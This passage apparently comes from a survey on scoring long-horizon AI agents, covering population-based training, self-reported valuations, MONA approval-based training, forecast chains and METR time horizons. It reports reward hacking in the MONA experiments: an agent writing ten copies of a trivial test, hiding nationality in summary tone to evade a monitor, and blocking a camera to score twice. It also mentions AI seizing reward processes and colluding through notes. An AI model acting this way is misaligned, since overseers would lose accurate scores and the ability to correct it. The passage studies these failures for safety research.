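The repaired method, FIRE PBT, recovered most of the lost accuracy with fewer than half as many workers. It didn't beat the hand-designed schedule, but that schedule depended on earlier experts knowing when to cut the learning rate. On two simulated walking tasks, FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than both the original method and a random choice of settings.

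FIRE PBT assumes that if two networks have similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will finish higher. This prediction is based on a short test and could be wrong for a task with late setbacks.

### The 2025 repair: let some trials wait longer

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) consider that assumption too strong. They argue that the best evidence of long-term performance comes from letting some agents train for longer before judging them. Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which replace their weakest agents every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps respectively.

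The groups also exchange agents, under rules that protect the slower groups. If an agent from a slower group outperforms a weak agent in a faster group, the weak agent copies everything from it, including its settings. If an agent from a faster group outperforms a weak agent in a slower group, the weak agent copies only what the better agent has learned and takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. This keeps a learning rate that has fallen too early from spreading to the slower groups.

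Doulazmi and colleagues compared this with the original method, which replaced agents every million steps, and with random search, which gave 32 agents random settings and replaced none of them. The tasks involve controlling simulated bodies. Each figure is a typical score over seven repetitions, with extreme results left out:

| Task | Random, 50 million steps | Original, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random, 1 billion | Original, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
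|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The problem is clearest on Walker2D, where the original method was about 500 points ahead of random search after 50 million steps. It gained only 48 points in the next 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. By the end, the original method trailed random search on every task except Hopper. In one Humanoid run, it stopped improving after 340 million steps. The researchers say Humanoid has dead ends, such as running on one leg, that an agent can leave only by doing much worse for a while.

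Part of the harm comes from the copying itself. In a separate test, the researchers fixed all the settings, so no learning rate could fall too early. On some tasks, the original method still did worse than leaving the agents alone, because repeated copying had made them too similar. But copying helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, because it spread the progress of lucky agents.

The results also support some early stopping. When Doulazmi and colleagues ran the original method with longer intervals between replacements, most versions beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Developers usually won't know the best interval in advance, which is the main argument for using several.

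### When an early ranking is good enough

Dalibard and Jaderberg note that poor settings often produce networks whose scores stay flat at the minimum. A developer loses little by stopping those trials. It is harder to decide whether to stop a trial that is working but behind the others.

Suppose trials are settling towards their final scores, and each is now within g points of its final score. A trial that leads by more than 2g will still lead at the end, because it can lose at most g and any other trial can gain at most g. For example, if image classifiers are within 3 points of their final accuracy after a tenth of their training, the developer can safely drop a network that is more than 6 points behind the leader at that stage, but not one that is 4 points behind.

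When no such limit is known, the correlation between early scores and final results is a rough guide to the risk of cutting a good trial. Suppose both are normally distributed across trials, and one trial would finish two standard deviations above the average. If the correlation is ρ, the chance that this trial survives a first cut that removes the lower-scoring half is Φ(2ρ/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

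| Correlation of early and final scores | Chance that the excellent trial survives |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 26% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 98% |

A moderately noisy early score can be good enough for one cut, particularly if several trials are excellent. Repeated cuts are riskier, since a good trial has to survive all of them. If early scores are negatively correlated with final results, as when the best plans have the highest early costs, the developer would do better to drop trials at random.

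A shop's balance in December includes whatever it earned by March, so the two balances will be correlated even if all the agents are equally skilled. If weekly gains are independent, luck alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 when the first balance is taken a quarter of the way through the year. To find out whether early scores reveal skill, a developer should compare them with the profits earned after the cut.

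That requires finishing some trials that the developer would otherwise have stopped. In the 64-trial example, the developer could pick eight trials at random and run them to the end whatever their scores. This would roughly triple the computing time of successive halving, to about 770 days, but that is still less than a fifth of the time needed to run every trial to the end. Eight trials give only a rough estimate, so the developer would have to combine them with those from later contests. Saving the state of each stopped trial also helps, because the developer can resume a simulated shop from where it stopped if the cut turns out to have been too early.

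## Who should set the interim scores?

Before December, any score for the shop agent depends on somebody's forecast of how the year will turn out. The agent could supply that forecast, since it knows the shop best. An overseer could judge each decision as the agent makes it. Or the developer could wait a few weeks and score an earlier forecast against a newer one.

### Traders who valued their own positions

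In 2012 an investment office of the American bank JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, according to the OCC (2013), a US bank regulator. Credit derivatives are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge against bad debts elsewhere in the bank.

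Many of these contracts had no single market price. Dealers quoted one price to buy and a higher one to sell, and the office's traders entered a value in that range in the daily accounts, usually the midpoint. If dealers would buy at 98 and sell at 102, a trader who enters 101 instead of 100 hides a loss of $100 million on contracts worth $10 billion, and can still point to a dealer's quote above 101.

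A US Senate investigation found that the traders began to favour prices at the better end of the range early in 2012. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but using midpoint prices would have put the losses at $593 million. The practice ended in May, after the bank told the office to value its contracts the same way the Investment Bank did.

According to the US securities regulator's statement *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (SEC, 2013), a control group inside the office was meant to catch false values set by the traders, but it was ineffective and too dependent on them. Spreadsheet mistakes and subjective methods made overvaluation easier. People who did not answer to the traders produced better figures. The Investment Bank's prices for the same kind of contract would have added about $750 million to the office's losses for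 the first quarter. The firms on the other side of the trades valued some positions $500 million lower than the traders did, and demanded collateral to match. Senior managers knew both facts by late April, but they did not properly inform the board's audit committee before the bank filed its results for the quarter. JPMorgan admitted all this and paid about $920 million in penalties to four regulators.

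The false values hid only a fraction of the final loss, and nobody can tell whether managers would have stopped the trading sooner if they had seen the true figures in March. But the case shows how self-scoring develops. Suppose a portfolio loses $100 million a week and its traders report a weekly loss of $20 million. The accounts overstate its value by $80 million after one week, $160 million after two and $240 million after three. The traders have to increase the overstatement every week to keep reporting the smaller loss.

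When the positions close at real prices, the entire hidden loss appears, so the weekly figures still add up to the true total. For the same reason, a far-sighted learner that sets its own value estimates gains nothing by inflating them, provided the run always continues until the real result replaces the last estimate. A near-sighted learner does gain, because it ignores the later correction. An agent also gains if inflated estimates keep its run from being ended early or get it a larger budget. A developer can still ask the shop agent for its forecast and evidence, but someone other than the agent has to turn them into a score.

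### An overseer who judges the future

A team at Google DeepMind proposed giving that job to an overseer, and then deliberately making the agent near-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

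MONA trains it to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For the supplier deal, rᴵ is −$900. If the overseer expects the savings to reach $1,960, rᴬ is +$1,960 and the agent learns to take the deal, even though nothing that happens after week 3 affects its reward.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. For example, an agent might make its accounts hard to audit in March and exploit that in April. Ordinary training would reinforce the March preparation with April's gain. Under MONA, the preparation is reinforced only by the reward it receives in March, and an overseer has little reason to approve of it. This works even if the overseer does not recognise the plan as a hack, as long as the preparatory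 step does not look useful.

As with exact value estimates, near-sighted training finds the best policy if the approval is exactly right. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for when the approval equals the value of some expert's policy from the next state onwards. At each step, the trained agent then takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it does at least as well as the expert and can do better, which a perfect imitator could not.

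### Ten copies of one test

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output, and then wrote the program. A second, fixed model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered difficult cases. The program's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the program's score. The researchers set aside 500 of the 1,149 problems for evaluation and ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each.

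Both methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the tests. Suppose careful tests leave the agent with a program that passes seven out of ten, while ten copies of one easy test leave it with a program that passes them all. Ignoring the length penalty, the two choices compare like this:

| Tests written | Test reward | Program reward | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
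|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten careful tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was doing what the fourth column rewards. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and output, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Because of the length penalty, this earned slightly more reward than actually sorting. Leaving out the call to the sorting function saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later the agent wrote a program that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list and earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on good tests that neither agent had seen.

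The last column of the table shows that MONA didn't teach the agent to write thorough tests either, because the rating ignored coverage. At the start of training, the agent's tests were mostly correct but somewhat narrow, and MONA gave it no incentive to make them trivial. That is a success for near-sighted training, but it depends on the agent starting with reasonable habits. The starting model was also so good at these problems that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this instruction affected what it explored.

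A second experiment used loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Each decision earned +1 if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat that limit. It never named a nationality, but it described English applicants' finances more negatively than identical finances from Welsh applicants, then rejected the negative summaries. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

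A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. In one experiment the researchers accidentally made it reward such mentions instead, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. This suggests that, in this task, the limit on the horizon accounted for nearly all of the effect and the approval for very little.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment needed longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees one go in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. If the honest plan takes 10 steps and the other takes 25, their rewards are

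1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and 2 − 0.25 = 1.75

Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy under the intended rules, in which the agent loses a point for a second box, and used that policy's value in each state as the overseer's approval. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it blocked the camera more often. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, some longer horizon gave good results without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, longer horizons were safe. A developer who doesn't know what the hack looks like can't know how many steps it takes, so the researchers recommend a cautious guess.

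Approval mattered much more here than in the loan task. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Yet it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, which suggests that having a bad overseer can be worse than having no overseer.

The researchers also trained small neural networks on the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data:

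| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA even stopped a network that began by hacking every time, so it can remove a hack as well as keep agents from discovering it. But the overseer in this experiment already knew the ideal move in every position, which real overseers have to estimate.

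Heath therefore replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. One model predicted the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour, another the chance that it was part of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best calibrated version produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time and mostly failed to do the task.

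This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to exploit the camera. Heath also attributes the failures to too little training. Since one of the two models had learned to recognise hacking, the setup doesn't test the case MONA is meant for, in which the overseer can't recognise it. Longer runs could show whether learned approval teaches the task before the agent finds a way to exploit the approval, as agents did with the step scorers that rewarded talk about strategy.

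### When approval depends on results

An overseer who waits to see what an action leads to before scoring it avoids guesswork, but the agent is then no longer near-sighted. If rᴬ is the actual sum of later rewards, then rᴵ + rᴬ is what ordinary training maximises, and every undeserved reward at the end of a plan is also credited to the step that prepared it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version on the loan task. They gave each rewritten application to a separate, frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the rewriting. This prevented the agent from arranging a private code with its later self, but the frozen model also tended to reject applications with gloomy summaries. The agent learned to write such summaries for English applicants, so the loan decisions again depended on nationality.

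Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally, which rules out anything the overseer couldn't carry out. In a looser version, the overseer asks whether the action looks useful given that the agent will carry on. The researchers expect this will often be the best choice, since judging a plan is easier than executing it. Approval depends more on results if the overseer finishes the task in a simulator or lets the agent do so, and most if the overseer waits for the real outcome, as in ordinary training.

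In between, the overseer can consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, but a correct forecast can do harm. Traders betting on the loan agent's reward might notice the hidden nationality, work out that the agent will score well, and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve of the hack without knowing about it.

This seems to contradict the earlier condition that a chain of scores should ultimately be checked against the real result, but the two pieces of advice suit different final scores. The shop's December balance is an excellent check on the weekly estimates if the money came from honest trade. If the agent can raise the balance by keeping goods it hasn't paid for, estimates trained on the balance will also go up when it does that.

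### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. In the shop, it could send the overseer a persuasive but false account of the supplier deal. Farquhar and colleagues confirm that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. They consider single-step hacks easier to catch, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

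The larger drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans whose early steps the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that strong players first took for a blunder and later admired (move 37 of the second game). An overseer would probably have marked it down. Go has a perfect final score, so holding AlphaGo to human judgment would have gained nothing. In a business with a flawed final score, a move that baffles the overseer might be brilliant or the start of a fraud, and MONA discourages it in either case.

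MONA does not guarantee safety either. An agent may stumble on the first half of a hack because that step earns reward on its own, or it may carry over bad behavior from earlier training. The researchers also tried to test MONA with several agents bidding in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude and MONA to prevent it, but the bidders ended up competing honestly under both methods, so the test was inconclusive.

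Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to monitor for reward hacking first, and do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They would reserve it for agents whose failures developers can't expect to detect, or for a safety property where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable. This advice is sensible up to a point, but the loan agent was an ordinary model for its time and learned to get past a monitor in two steps.

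### Scoring each forecast against the next

A third way to set a score is to wait for the outcome. Arun, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines a model whose developers have always rewarded it within a month of its answers. If a question resolved in that time, the reward depended on accuracy; otherwise, another model graded the answer immediately. The model is therefore excellent at one-month forecasts, but on three-month questions it gives polished reasoning that a grader would rate highly and that turns out to be wrong.

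To get an honest forecast in August of an election on 7 November, Arun would ask the model on 7 August what it will predict on 7 September about its own prediction on 7 October. In September the developer scores the August answer and asks for a new one. The October question is simply who will win, and the election settles that score. With made-up forecasts for one candidate, who wins, the chain looks like this:

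| Date | Forecast | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 60% | 55%, the September forecast | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | 55% | 70%, the October forecast | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | 70% | 100%, the result | 0.0900 |

Every score arrives within a month, yet each depends indirectly on the election. In October, the model does best by giving its honest probability. In September, its best prediction of an honest October forecast is its current honest probability, because if it expected to be more optimistic in a month, it should be more optimistic already. The same reasoning applies in August.

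Arun uses the arithmetic of temporal difference learning for a different purpose. The model is supposed to be a good forecaster already, and the developer explains the scoring to give it a reason to try. If the explanation works, the first forecast could be good before any training on the chain.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose the model likes optimistic answers as well as high scores. It chooses its forecast p to maximise the expected value of

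−(p − q)² + cp

where q is the figure that will score it and c is the strength of the bias. If the model expects q to be m on average, the slope of this expression is −2(p − m) + c, which is zero at

p = m + c/2

The October forecast is therefore too high by c/2. The September forecast includes that error and adds another c/2, and the August forecast adds c/2 more. With n forecasts in the chain, the first is too high by nc/2.

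Take c = 0.04, which adds two percentage points at each step, and a candidate whose true chance is 50 per cent. The forecast made on 7 August then depends on how often the developer asks:

| Scoring | Forecasts in the chain | August forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the election | 1 | 52% |
| Monthly | 3 | 56% |
| Weekly | 13 | 76% |
| Daily | 92 | 100%, the highest possible |

Shorter steps suit a more near-sighted model but multiply its bias. The developer should use the longest steps over which the model's score still affects its behavior.

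Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the same bias compounds. The best forecast becomes p = m + cp(1 − p), so a small bias c multiplies the odds by roughly 1 + c at each step. A bias of 0.1, for example, raises the odds by about 10% per step.

Bias accumulates like this only if each forecaster has it and predicts that the next one will have it too. If the August model wrongly predicted that its successors would be unbiased, it would answer 52 per cent however long the chain was. If the model is instead bad at judging elections, that error enters once, in the last forecast, and the earlier forecasts repeat it without adding to it.

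Arun expects training to correct the bias, because every inflated forecast produces a visible error at the next step. The correction may be slow, since a two-point bias worsens the model's expected score by only 0.02² = 0.0004 per forecast. The election result is also very noisy, because even a candidate with an even chance ends up at 0 or 100. Detecting a two-point bias in the last forecast at a t-statistic of 2 would take about 2,500 independent elections. Successive forecasts differ much less from each other. If their monthly changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 questions are enough to detect the bias at the earlier steps. Training could therefore remove most of the accumulated bias well before it fixed the final forecast.

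### What a chain of forecasts needs

The final result has to be trustworthy. Arun is thinking partly of the distant possibility that AI systems seize control of the reward process before a question resolves, and that a forecaster might then aim to please them. A more ordinary problem is that the result could measure the wrong thing. Suppose developers ask which method of auditing AI models will work best, and settle the question by trying each method on test models with deliberate flaws. The forecaster will back the method that catches those flaws, whether or not it catches real ones.

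The forecasts must not change the event they predict. A published election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a model whether their rivals will stay cautious over the next six months. The model predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast is scored as correct even though it helped start the race. This is a serious limit for agents, because the shop agent's developer wants forecasts in order to act on them. If a low forecast in March leads the developer to close the shop, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The problem would be worse if the developer trained the agent to raise the forecast, since the agent could then look for ways to tamper with whatever determines whether the forecast was right.

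The model also has to believe that the scoring will happen. If it suspects that it is in a test and that nobody will score its forecast in September, it may go back to giving answers that only look good. This doubt does harm when the model expects some other reward in the meantime. Without such a reward, doubt does little harm, because the forecast that is best when the score is certain is also best when the score has an even chance of arriving.

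Arun reports no experiment. The long record of temporal difference learning is no substitute for one, because it doesn't show whether describing the incentives to a model changes how hard it tries, which is the doubtful part.

For many questions, the developer can score a forecast without waiting for the outcome. A language model learns about the world from text collected up to some date. If that date was in January and the developer trains the model in June, the model hasn't read about the five months of events in between. The developer can ask it for a five-month forecast and immediately score the answer against what happened. Older collections of text would allow forecasts several years ahead, but the developer would have to start from a model trained only on old data.

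This removes the chain and its accumulating bias, so it seems the better first choice for training a forecaster. But if the model can search for background, a document written after the event may reveal the answer. Past events also can't show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, so they are of little use for judging this agent's supplier deal. And a model that optimizes only for quick rewards might distinguish a question about next year, which has no answer yet, from its training questions.

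### Traders who can't wait for the event

Financial markets have long had chains of this kind. Most traders sell long before a distant event settles what an asset is worth, so their profit depends on the price the next buyer will pay. In *Arbitrage Chains*, Dow and Gorton (1993) argue that such a trader will buy on private news about a distant event only if another informed trader is likely to push the price up before the first has to sell. That later trader faces the same problem, so the price reflects the news only if an unbroken chain of informed traders is likely to extend to the event.

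Suppose somebody learns in January that a company will win a large contract in December. Each informed trader can hold the shares for only one month, pays $2 in costs, and gains $10 if another informed trader buys during the next month. Buying is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 20 per cent. Suppose also that this chance is high in every month except June, when it is only 10 per cent. May's trader stays out. April's trader would have to sell in May, expects no buyer then, and stays out too. The same reasoning keeps out every earlier trader, so the price doesn't reflect the news for the first five months. Dow and Gorton conclude that traders with short horizons leave prices inefficient until the event is close enough.

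The developer of a forecasting chain has an advantage because it can guarantee in advance that someone will ask the September question. A forecaster also doesn't have to pay $2 to take part. But the warning applies to any training scheme in which good early work earns a score only if a later judge notices it. If the reviewers in June never look at supplier contracts, an agent that optimizes for its next review has no reason to negotiate a good contract in May.

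### Forecasts that drift towards what everyone knows

Even an unbroken chain can lose information. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) starts with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Traders who have to guess the average opinion lean on information that everybody shares.

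Suppose a public report values an asset at 50 and its true value is 80. Each trader also has a private estimate, right on average and exactly as reliable as the report, and so believes in a value halfway between the two. The average belief is 65. Now ask the traders to guess that average. Each knows that the others have read the same report, so each gives it half the weight once more, and the average guess is 57.5. Ask them to guess the average guess and the answer falls to 53.75. In general, if the public information has precision α (one divided by its variance) and each private estimate has precision β, the weight left on the true value after k rounds is

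(β / (α + β))ᵏ

The rest of the weight goes to the public report, so a long enough chain ends up repeating it. In Allen and colleagues' full model, where traders live for two periods and care about the next price, prices depend too heavily on public information and react slowly to changes in real value.

The same thing would happen to Arun's chain if a separate model made each forecast and passed nothing on. With the figures above, the October forecast would average 65, the September forecast 57.5 and the August forecast 53.75. Each model would be making the best prediction of the next one's answer, with no bias toward pessimism, so training on the chain's own scores would not correct the error. The error disappears if each forecaster sees everything its predecessors saw, because the chain then works like a single forecaster, whose expectation of its own later expectation is just its present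 expectation. Averages of different people's expectations lack this property because those people hold different information.

Developers should therefore keep the evidence behind each score as well as the score. If a new reviewer scores the shop every week from the sales figures alone, each will learn to ignore anything the other weeks' reviewers couldn't know, such as how well the supplier behaved on a visit. Passing on notes solves this problem, but the forecaster could then write notes in August that steer September's answer towards its own. Arun raises the possibility of such collusion and is unsure how serious it would be.

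### Giving the forecaster and the overseer different jobs

Suppose the shop agent proposes in week 3 to take delivery of $600 of goods and never pay for them. If the agent scored itself, it could report any score. A forecaster trained on December balances would raise its prediction by as much as $600, and the higher prediction might well be accurate, since some suppliers don't pursue their debts. An overseer who reads the plan would reject it at once.

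The overseer is a worse judge of the supplier change than the forecaster. A person who sees $900 leave the account may not guess that the savings will reach $1,960, but a forecaster that has learned from a hundred finished shops probably will. So a developer could let the forecaster estimate the money and let the overseer veto any step whose purpose it can't explain or accept. The overseer has to make that decision before seeing the forecast, because otherwise it may approve a step just because the number is high, as the overseer did in Farquhar and colleagues' prediction-market example.

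This arrangement is less protective than MONA because the forecasts make the reward depend on results. A hack whose every step looks harmless would pass the veto and earn credit from the forecaster. The veto would also block some good plans whose value only the forecaster can identify. The veto should be stricter when the agent can more easily corrupt the December balance. It can be lenient for a simulated shop whose developer can audit every transaction.

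## How well do short tests predict performance on long tasks?

A short test of an AI agent is a surrogate for its long-run performance. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out two conditions for relying on a surrogate in medical research. The surrogate must predict the long-term result, and once researchers know its value, also knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve their prediction. The surrogate therefore has to capture every way the treatment affects the result. A week's profit fails the second condition for the supplier deal, because the deal also affects the December balance through 49 weeks of lower bills.

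The best-known failure of a short test comes from heart drugs. After a heart attack, patients whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they also prevent deaths. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra beats were suppressed, so the drugs had already passed the short test in everyone compared. These patients were then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or take a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent).

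Extra heartbeats were a real warning sign in untreated patients, but the drugs affected the heart in other ways and could themselves trigger fatal rhythms. If suppressing the extra beats had saved one patient in a hundred, the drugs would have had to kill almost six in a hundred through their other effects to produce these figures.

### A surrogate that worked

A single short-term measure rarely captures every way a treatment affects the long-term result, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang (2019) combine several into a surrogate index. They use older data to learn how the long-term result depends on the short-term measures, then use those measures to predict each person's long-term result in a new experiment. The estimated effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

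Researchers could have estimated a California job-training programme's effect on average employment over nine years using only employment rates from the first year and a half. The standard error would have been 35 per cent smaller than if they had waited for the nine-year figures. The early estimate is less noisy because it leaves out chance variation in the later years, but it would also miss any late effect that the early employment rates didn't reflect.

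The method also requires the short-term measures to predict the result in the new experiment as they did in the old data. This condition is hard to meet for AI agents, because a relationship found among last year's agents may not hold for agents trained in a new way. Even within the California programme, early employment predicted later results more reliably for some comparisons than for others. Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman (2006) compared training that pushed people to find a job quickly with training that emphasised education. Quick placement did better at first, but its advantage shrank over time.

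*The Horizon Gap* also warns that when developers train agents on step-by-step scores and then evaluate them on similar ones, both sets of scores may rest on the same mistaken idea of progress. If so, the evaluation will not expose the mistake. A trial that admitted only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, and then judged the drugs by extra heartbeats, would have had the same weakness.

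### A constant chance of failure

The simplest way to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones is to assume that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in 2025, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. If H is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

chance of success on a task of t hours = 2^(−t/H)

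An agent that succeeds half the time on 8-hour tasks would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes. Its chance of success would halve with every 8 hours of task length, falling to about 3 per cent on a 40-hour task.

Ord was explaining data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. In METR's first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks. Ord's formula predicts 80 per cent success on 19-minute tasks, which is reasonably close to the measured 15 minutes.

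METR itself fits a logistic curve, in which success falls more slowly on very long tasks. A simple curve of this type is 1/(1 + t/H), which reaches 80 per cent at a quarter of H, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. With H at 8 hours, the two curves compare like this:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
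| 40 hours | 3% | 17% |
| 400 hours | practically zero | 2% |

For tasks of up to 8 hours, the two curves are never more than five percentage points apart. Detecting a four-point gap at a t-statistic of 2 would take more than 400 independent tasks of the right length. Yet at 40 hours, the success rate predicted by one curve is more than five times that predicted by the other. A developer whose tests all take less than a day will have great difficulty telling which curve is right.

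### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence about the constant-rate model. METR runs each agent six times on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every hour of every task carried the same risk of failure, six identical results would occur on only 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks, rather than about two-thirds.

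An agent's failures depend heavily on the task, which affects how well its success on short tasks predicts its success on long ones. Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting through each hour on half of all tasks, and a 50 per cent chance on the other half. It succeeds on 72.5 per cent of 1-hour tasks. A developer who assumed that this hourly rate applied to every task would predict 8 per cent success on 8-hour tasks, but the true figure is 33 per cent, nearly all of it from the easier half.

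Task length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human task time, one that succeeded on 97 per cent of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 63 per cent of 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the length of tasks that AI could complete from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

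### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) removed most differences between tasks by having models repeat one simple operation. Each model had a list pairing words with numbers. In every turn, it received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

When a single mistake can ruin a long task, small differences in accuracy per step matter a great deal. If errors are independent and an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a perfect run falls to half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. On a test of 100 separate steps, the weaker agent would make one mistake on average and the stronger would usually make none. The test could easily fail to distinguish them, even though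 the stronger agent can complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of a perfect run.

The models' accuracy per step also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the history shown to a model so that a chosen share of its earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. This effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models trained to reason before answering. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in one reply, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 and the next best model completed 432.

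*h1* found an even sharper decline in a small language model. Its researchers joined school mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. The model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems, from which we can calculate what independent errors would predict:

| Problems in the chain | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% |
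| 3 | 56.8% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% |

The substituted numbers may explain part of the gap by making the later problems harder. But more practice on single problems raised success on two-problem chains to only 39.4 per cent, while training on chains of up to five problems raised it to 58.5 per cent. The chains evidently required skills that single problems did not test or teach, such as keeping track of earlier results. The 2026 experiment with 4-step and 16-step tasks also suggests this, since its model got worse at later stages even when the researchers supplied a correct history.

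The constant-rate formula therefore underestimates success on long tasks when easy and hard tasks are mixed together, and overestimates it when an agent's mistakes accumulate or its memory fails. Developers who use the formula should at least check its predictions on tasks several times longer than those used to estimate H.

### How METR measures a time horizon

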